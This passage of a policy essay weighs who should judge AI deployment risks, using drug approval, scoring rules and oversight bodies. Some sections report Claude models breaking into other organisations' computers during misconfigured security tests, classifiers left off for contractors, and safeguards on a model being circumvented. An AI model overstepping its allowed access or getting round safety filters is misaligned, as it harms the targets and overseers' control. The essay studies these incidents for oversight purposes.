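Not all of the provisional approvals were late, since some were less than two years old. But other studies also found long delays. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs, of which 16 still lacked full approval. Nine of the 16 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and three had trials that had ended without reported results. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that one in five confirmatory trials outside cancer failed to meet the FDA's requirements. One use stayed on the market for more than 11 years before it was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked.

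A manufacturer already selling its drug has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. Among cancer drugs that eventually won full approval, the median wait was 2.8 years if the trial had begun before accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it hadn't. An early start may not explain all of that difference, because the better drugs also got through faster. Tibau and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors treat a delayed trial as a warning sign, much as Milgrom's buyer treats a seller's silence. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

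The promised evidence can also turn out to be weak. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer for only a third of the cancer uses with full approval. In the study of 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial for 23 of them used indirect measures of benefit, as the trials behind their initial approval had. The hospital network should therefore require the vendor to report the effect on deaths, because the vendor may otherwise provide only another AUC after two years.

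The FDA may still have been right not to wait. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the outcomes for 178,708 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs early. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that the manufacturer later withdrew, and fewer than half took one that prolonged survival. But early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life and cost Medicare about $263,000 extra per year gained. Three approvals accounted for 68% of those years. Nobody could be sure beforehand which three they would be, which is a good reason both to approve drugs provisionally and to promptly withdraw approval from those that fail.

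### Scoring a judge across many decisions

One bad outcome doesn't make a bad judge. A record of many decisions is more informative, and anyone can score it if the judge states a probability each time. The Brier score is the average of

*(f − o)²*

where *f* is the probability the judge gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three judges assess the same ten tools, and seven of the tools turn out to work:

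| Judge | Probability given that each tool works | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 0.25 |
| B | 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| C | 90% for six, which all work, and 40% for four, one of which works | 0.09 |

Judge A was so overconfident that she did no better than someone who said 50% every time. Judge B had the right average but couldn't tell the tools apart, and Judge C mostly could.

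The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that judges get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a judge believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, her expected score is

*p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)*

Her report affects only the term *(f − p)²*, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Some other scoring rules lack this property. If the network scored judges by the absolute difference between *f* and *o*, a judge who believed the probability was 70% would get the best average score by reporting 100%.

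Ten decisions are too few to show firmly which judge is better. If 70% of such tools work, there is a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten will, and Judge A would then beat Judge B. The network also never learns how a refused tool would have performed, unless it runs some refused tools silently. A rating in words, such as Anthropic's "very low", cannot be given a Brier score.

Numerical risk estimates don't make judgements about rare catastrophes much easier to check either. A judge who puts the yearly risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 1% will both score almost perfectly for accuracy after every year without a catastrophe.

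### The rule of three

How long would it take to find out which of them was right? Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

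*p ≈ 3/n*

This is the rule of three. It approximates the formula used earlier for Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, and it works well when *n* is above about 30.

The vendor says its tool causes one death in every 10,000 visits. If 30,000 visits passed without such a death, the network could be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than the vendor claims. Its departments receive that many visits in under four months, so the network could test the claim quickly, provided that someone can recognise the deaths the tool causes.

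For a catastrophe, each year counts as one trial. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%, the break-even probability in the earlier example. By the exact formula, four years without one rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. Counting five companies separately would shorten the wait to 600 years, but only if their risks were independent and their models, which change every few months, stayed the same.

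A period without incidents should barely change the view of someone who starts out undecided about how likely a rare, serious failure is. If they think a yearly chance of 0.01% and one of 1% are equally likely, then after ten years without a failure they should still give the higher figure a 48% chance of being right. METR counted several weeks of public use without a major incident in favour of Claude Opus 4.6, but those weeks were good evidence only against common failures and almost none against rare ones.

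### Near misses

Catastrophes usually need several things to go wrong, and some of those happen often enough to measure. Suppose a company's safeguards fail about once a year, a capable attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting each failure, and the attack then has a 10% chance of succeeding. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1%. In a decade the company would see about ten safeguard failures, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur, though it would still have to guess the other two figures.

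Somebody also has to notice the near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a review it began only after events at OpenAI, according to thezvi. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

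Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but by the same formula as before, a search that finds four out of four could still miss as many as 53% of incidents. The company also already knew what these four looked like.

Outsiders can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. Anthropic had its own model Claude Mythos 5 review part of the August Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the review criticised the company for completely redacting one of the incidents most informative about alignment instead of publishing a less detailed version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

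### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

The August report also contained a serious correction. In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting its more capable models with classifiers, programs that block answers useful for making a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access to the models without this protection and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

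Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open. The report listed the people who could use the company's models without the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The contractors weren't on the list. In August, the company retroactively raised its February rating for known kinds of weapon from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

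There is no sign that anyone used the gap to make a weapon. Anthropic had a model scan everything the users had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only 30 of the 378, that group could still include about 35 bad transcripts. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have caused real danger. This seems reasonable, because most of the conversations were short and Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need help over weeks or months. The company was more worried that there might be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

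Anthropic's engineers could have found the gap in May 2025 by testing every route to the model with a question that the classifiers should block. The red-teamers were getting unblocked answers for months, though they may have assumed that this was intentional. The company also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for finding a way past the classifiers, and more than 100 of them were active each month. But they worked through special accounts where the classifiers were on, so they had no way to discover that the classifiers were off elsewhere.

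An outside reviewer could have found the gap by February, but only by asking for a list of every route to the models and testing each one. Reading the report wouldn't have been enough, because its writers hadn't considered the contractor platforms. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments dealt with other threats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now require an outside review of a Risk Report, but it hadn't asked for one when the August report came out.

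The "very low" rating relied on a false belief about who had unfiltered access, and a Brier score would not have caught the mistake. Nobody made a weapon, so a numerical version of the rating would have scored almost perfectly. For rare catastrophes, an overseer should therefore score the factual claims behind a rating. Someone can check a claim such as "only these users are exempt from the filters" in a week, and a deployer that often gets such claims wrong deserves less trust on the claims nobody can check.

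### Making the deployer pay for its mistakes

A deployer has more reason to run such checks if it has to pay for the harm it causes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US courts can find negligence when someone skips a reasonable precaution, even an uncommon one. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court might find an AI company negligent for skipping a cheap test of its safeguards, even if no competitor ran one.

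Liability works fairly well for the triage tool. If the tool kills 10 people a year and the vendor must pay $10 million for each death, it owes $100 million a year and will try hard to reduce the deaths. But families have to prove that the software was responsible. If they can prove this in only two of the ten cases, the vendor pays $20 million and has a fifth of the incentive.

A catastrophe would bankrupt the company before it had paid for all the harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. But the company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. If it also earned the full $10 billion benefit from the deployment, it would profit on average as long as the probability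 of catastrophe stayed below 20% a year.

Insurance can help because an insurer has to price the risk before anything goes wrong. It can inspect the company, demand better safeguards and charge more if it doesn't get them. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, which don't exist for events that have never happened, and they cap what they pay. Even a $50 billion policy would raise the money available in this example to only 1% of the loss, and the insurer would have no reason to worry about the rest.

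The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps US nuclear operators' liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. They still think liability caps could be useful in AI, as a reward for companies that accept rigorous safety standards.

Since nobody can collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, a government might fine companies for the failures that come before one, such as leaving a filter off for eleven months. Companies might then stop looking for such failures, or stop admitting to them. US aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, while the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report promptly. An AI regulator could waive the fine for a gap a company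 finds and discloses within, say, 30 days, and charge the full amount if somebody else finds it first.

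## The possible judges compared

Registered pass marks, critics and later checks improve the evidence, but somebody still has to make the decision. Everyone else must decide whether to believe that person, usually without being able to follow the technical argument.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that laypeople can sometimes find good reasons to trust one expert over another, and suggests looking at five things:

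- the arguments each expert makes
- how many other experts agree with each
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but can notice when one of two disagreeing experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not proof, and warns that a polished debater can look better informed than she is. A hospital board could check whether the triage vendor has answered each of its critic's objections. This test works less well for METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so outsiders can't follow the whole argument.

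Counting experts is less reliable than it seems. Suppose a reviewer calls a risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 30% of the time when it isn't. Someone who started out undecided should be 75% sure that the risk is low after reading one such review. A second review that agrees multiplies the odds by

*P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)*

If the second reviewer works independently and is equally good, they are three times as likely to agree with the first when the first is right as when the first is wrong, so their agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 75% to 90%. But if the second reviewer is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong, the reader should stay at 75%. Goldman shows that the same holds for any number of such followers.

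Reviewers of AI companies often start from a report the company wrote, so they can repeat its mistakes. For example, ten reviewers of Anthropic's February report could all have agreed with its rating for known kinds of weapons without learning that contractors had unfiltered access.

Credentials are little help so far, because there is no established way to certify people who assess the most capable models. In November, Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord asks companies to hire independent assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence means. The gap she describes is real, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards.

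An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies, though the companies may also have funded studies of more promising drugs. For AI, checking interests quickly counts against the deployer but does little to rank the other judges, since most people with good access need the company's permission or used to work in the industry.

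Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging an expert. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore confirm that an expert's past predictions came true without understanding how she made them. The same check works for a vendor's forecasts of treatment times or a company's claims about who has unfiltered access, but not for catastrophes, because nobody has a record of predicting them.

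*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should stop looking for such tests, since they don't reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgement. That seems too pessimistic here. Goldman's tests may not identify the best judge of an AI system, but they give good reason to reject one who profits from approval or whose checkable claims keep turning out false.

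### Seven candidates

The four conditions of credibility give a rough comparison of the people and bodies who might decide:

| Judge | Access | Competence | Freedom from a stake | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives and board | Best | High | Poor | To shareholders, and to courts for harm someone can trace |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Poor if the company chooses and pays | Mainly through reputation |
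| A government evaluation institute | Whatever companies agree to | High, but with few staff | Good | To ministers |
| A licensing regulator | Can demand evidence | Expensive to build | Fairly good, but open to capture and political pressure | To lawmakers and courts, mostly for bad approvals |
| An agency buying the system | Can demand evidence as a condition of sale | Often low | Mixed, since it wants its purchase to succeed | To the public it serves |
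| A court | Can compel evidence | Low without expert witnesses | Very good | Through appeals |
| A panel of citizens | Whatever the organisers show | Low at first | Good | Almost none |

### Company boards and hired auditors

Executives know the most about the system and can redesign it as well as approve or refuse it, which is the best argument for letting them decide. But they profit from approval. A board committee with independent members should have less of a stake, but it gets most of its information from the executives.

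The White House Accord relies on both boards and auditors. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

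In December, the companies agreed that each should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about boards is even weaker, because each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

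Hired auditors can start quickly, without a new law or agency, and companies may show them things they would hesitate to show a government. But the companies will choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Their task is also narrow. They assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every filter worked as designed, even if the company should not have released the model.

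Two proposals in Congress would have the government license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies' safety claims. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June and introduced the second, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that under the FRONTIER Act a firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

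A licence that the government can revoke would make these firms more answerable than ordinary contractors. But AI companies would still pay the firms, and Sexton warns that the firms could become rubber stamps. He also points out that neither proposal requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released to the public.

### Government evaluators and the secret review

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests AI models. It doesn't depend on fees from AI companies and can use classified information about threats more easily than a private auditor can. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and Sexton thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. A company that sells $10 billion of a single product each year could pay that with 1% of those sales.

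The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead model evaluation. The government has instead given much of the work to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the review covers, and developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

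Participation is formally voluntary. Just Security notes that the order doesn't create a licensing system, and argues that the president couldn't lawfully create one without authority from Congress. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and the treatment of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gives that view some support.

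On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that led to the suspension of Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who hadn't taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton says had similar abilities, faced no such order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. That is possible, but the evidence is thin, because officials who panicked about a real weakness could have acted the same way. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the government's reasons.

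The administration completed its review framework around 1 August and kept it secret. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential, but argues that sharing the rest only with the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller developers and make regulatory capture easier.

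The campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for the documents a week earlier. On 30 October, the government replied that all 30 relevant records, including the seven-page framework itself, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It said that releasing classified material could gravely damage national security. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

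Some secrecy is justified, for example about the test questions. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that export-control rules have long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the government to state five things, none of which would reveal a test question: what makes a model subject to review, what happens when the 30 days run out, how it chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

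The secrecy gives outsiders little reason to believe that the reviewers are making excellent decisions, though they may be. De Mooy also writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, which removes one of the few ways to check.

### Regulators with legal powers

A licensing regulator can demand evidence and stop a product before anyone is hurt. The FDA has this power over medical AI, so a tool like the hospital network's might need the FDA's permission in the US. But a regulator can be slow, and a government that controls releases can use that power for purposes other than safety. Sexton lists both as drawbacks of letting CAISI decide, but still prefers either CAISI or licensed auditors to the current improvisation.

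The European Union leaves the first decision with the company and gives a regulator the power to intervene. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter define in advance which risks they will accept. They commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

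The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that doesn't want an evaluator a reason to offer unattractive terms. The AI Office should therefore check the terms offered.

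### Buyers, courts and citizens

A buyer can refuse a product without any new law, and can test it on its own cases to see both the benefits and the harms. An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, write down the expected benefits and possible harms, obtain a review from someone who didn't help develop it, and have a named person accept the risk.

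That signature makes one person answerable, which few of the other arrangements do. But the independent reviewer may work for the agency that wants the system, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. A buyer also has little reason to consider harm to people outside its own programmes. An agency buying a general-purpose model to answer letters, for example, would see little need to assess whether the model could also help terrorists.

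Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its witnesses answer hostile questions. They also have long experience of weighing benefits against risks. In many US states, a jury deciding whether a product had a defective design compares the design's dangers with its usefulness and with the cost of a safer alternative. But cases usually reach court only after somebody has been hurt, and the jury depends on experts hired by the two sides. Many cases also settle before trial. In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead, but the parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could weigh the product's benefits against its risks.

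A panel of randomly chosen citizens has no product to sell, and its members belong to the public that would bear the risk. Belgium brought together 60 citizens in 2024 to discuss AI, though they advised on policy and didn't judge particular systems. The organisers of a panel choose its speakers and documents, so a slanted briefing could easily mislead members who are new to the subject. Members also rarely face consequences for a mistake once the panel ends. They are better placed to judge how much risk a given benefit is worth than to estimate the risk.

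### Who has to weigh the benefits

Few of the current or proposed rules require anyone to compare benefits with risks:

| Arrangement | Legal force | Must anyone weigh the benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No. Its four layers concern controls on risk |
| US review before release | Voluntary on paper | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| Independent verification bills | Proposed | Neither requires a decision on release |
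| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | No. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| US rules for agencies' own AI | Binding on agencies | Agencies must document expected benefits, but have no formula for comparing them with harms |

The 2024 version of the US agency rules went further and barred agencies from using a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The clearest requirement to weigh benefits against catastrophic risks from the most capable models is still the one Anthropic wrote for itself.

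A rule about risk alone is simpler to apply and harder to game, since a deployer can't excuse a serious danger by promising large benefits. But it can exclude a system that saves more people than it kills, as a fixed limit on deaths from triage tools can.

### How the US reviewed risky pathogen research

The US government once tried giving different parts of a benefit-risk decision to different bodies. In October 2014, it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and began reviewing which ones were worth doing. Researchers hoped such experiments would help them recognise threatening viruses early and prepare vaccines. Critics feared an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

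The National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, commissioned the company Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, interpreted the analysis and made recommendations. Officials then wrote the policy, and the funding agency still made the final decision on each grant.

The process had strengths. Gryphon's report ran to about 1,000 pages, and critics could read it before the board finished its work. The board concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of the experiments raised enough concern to need extra oversight. It also accepted that some research should never be funded because its benefits couldn't justify its risks. Both conclusions were more useful than arguing over whether such research was good or bad in general.

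The analysis was less helpful for comparing risks and benefits directly. Gryphon estimated many of the accident risks numerically, often relative to those of natural strains, but described the benefits in words. The board therefore couldn't subtract one from the other, and it set no figure for how much risk a given benefit could justify.

Experts also disagreed about the probability of a pandemic, by a factor of more than three million. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01–0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic, or one every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the best-known laboratories, replied that his own work would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier had an obvious stake, which counts against him on one of Goldman's tests, but he also knew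 his own safety measures best, which counts in his favor on another.

Critics also complained that NIH paid for the research, hired the analyst and managed the advisory board, so it was involved in all three tasks even though they were divided among separate bodies.

The system that followed had a similar weakness. From December 2017, funding agencies referred risky proposals to the Department of Health and Human Services, where a review group considered whether the benefits justified the risks. The agency that wanted to fund the work therefore decided whether anyone else would review it, much as Anthropic's executives presumably decide whether marginal risk played a major role in their own argument. Agencies referred only a handful of proposals in the first five years. Lipsitch and Inglesby criticised the department for not publishing the reviewers' names or reasoning. In January 2023, the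 Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department hadn't given agencies a clear standard for deciding which research to refer.

The original pause lasted three years and halted about 20 projects, though NIH let around half of them resume early. In May 2025, President Trump again paused funding for this kind of dangerous research and ordered a new policy, so the earlier process hadn't settled the question.

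### Dividing the decision into three tasks

The pathogen review had experts and an official decision-maker, but nobody decided how much risk a benefit was worth. A fuller version would have experts estimate the benefits and risks, the public or its representatives decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and an accountable body apply that rule to each case.

Suppose experts estimate that an AI model will bring $10 billion a year in benefits and has a 0.05% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes a simple cost-benefit test. But lawmakers might require the benefits to be at least ten times the expected loss, because most of the people who could die never agreed to take the risk. The model would then fail, since its benefits are only twice the expected loss. AI experts have no special authority to choose between these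 two tests.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service in England should pay for new drugs, uses a similar arrangement. The manufacturer submits its evidence, an independent academic team criticises it, and a committee applies a public threshold and publishes its reasons. For many years, NICE usually approved a drug if it cost less than £20,000–£30,000 for each extra year of healthy life.

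NICE has also asked the public about values, through its Citizens Council. In 2006, most council members wanted NICE sometimes to pay more to rescue an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt that as a rule because the money would come from the care of other patients, whom nobody could identify. The citizens could influence the trade-off, but NICE, which had to balance the whole budget, made the decision.

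Making the threshold public didn't guarantee that it was a good one. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service could gain a year of healthy life for about £13,000 by spending the money elsewhere. A drug that cost £30,000 per healthy year would therefore deprive other patients of about 2.3 such years for each one it provided. In December 2025, the government nevertheless agreed to raise the threshold to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade agreement with the US. Elected representatives had set the trade-off, and the interests of drug companies and exporters had influenced it. But because the threshold was an explicit number, the economists could estimate how much too high it was, which nobody can do with Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test".

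### Facts, values and delay

One objection to the proposal is that the tasks don't separate cleanly. The experts' rule for counting deaths caused by the triage tool already contains a value judgement, as in Douglas's example of the rat livers.

If the experts report the result under each counting rule, the panel can see whether the choice of rule matters. Suppose the tool prevents 40 deaths and the panel wants at least three prevented for each one caused. The tool passes if the experts count 6 or 10 deaths caused by it but fails if they count 15, so the panel should ask about the rule. If the panel wanted only two prevented for each one caused, the tool would pass under every rule and the choice would not matter.

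Having lawmakers set the trade-off doesn't help when experts' risk estimates differ by a factor of three million. Almost any trade-off would approve Fouchier's experiments on his estimate, and many would refuse them on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The deciding body then has to choose which experts to believe, and it should have to explain that choice in public. For the most capable AI models, choosing which experts to believe may often be the hardest part of the decision.

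Delay is a more practical objection. If the experts, the citizens and the deciding body each took three months in turn to review a triage tool that saves a net 30 lives a year, about 22 more people would die during the review. Companies also replace their best AI models every few months, so a nine-month review might approve a model that is already out of date.

Most of that delay is avoidable, because lawmakers can set the trade-off once for a whole class of systems. Experts can start their estimates while the developer is still testing the model, and only the final decision has to wait for the test results. Sexton also suggests giving access first to the people who defend critical infrastructure, which would deliver some of the benefits sooner.

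De Mooy wants a fixed time limit, with the model released automatically if the reviewers miss it. That would stop officials from refusing a model by never answering, and would suit most systems. But for a model that might cause a catastrophe, it would also reward a developer for sending its data late. The clock should therefore start only when the developer has handed over everything the reviewers asked for, and stop whenever the developer fails to answer a question.
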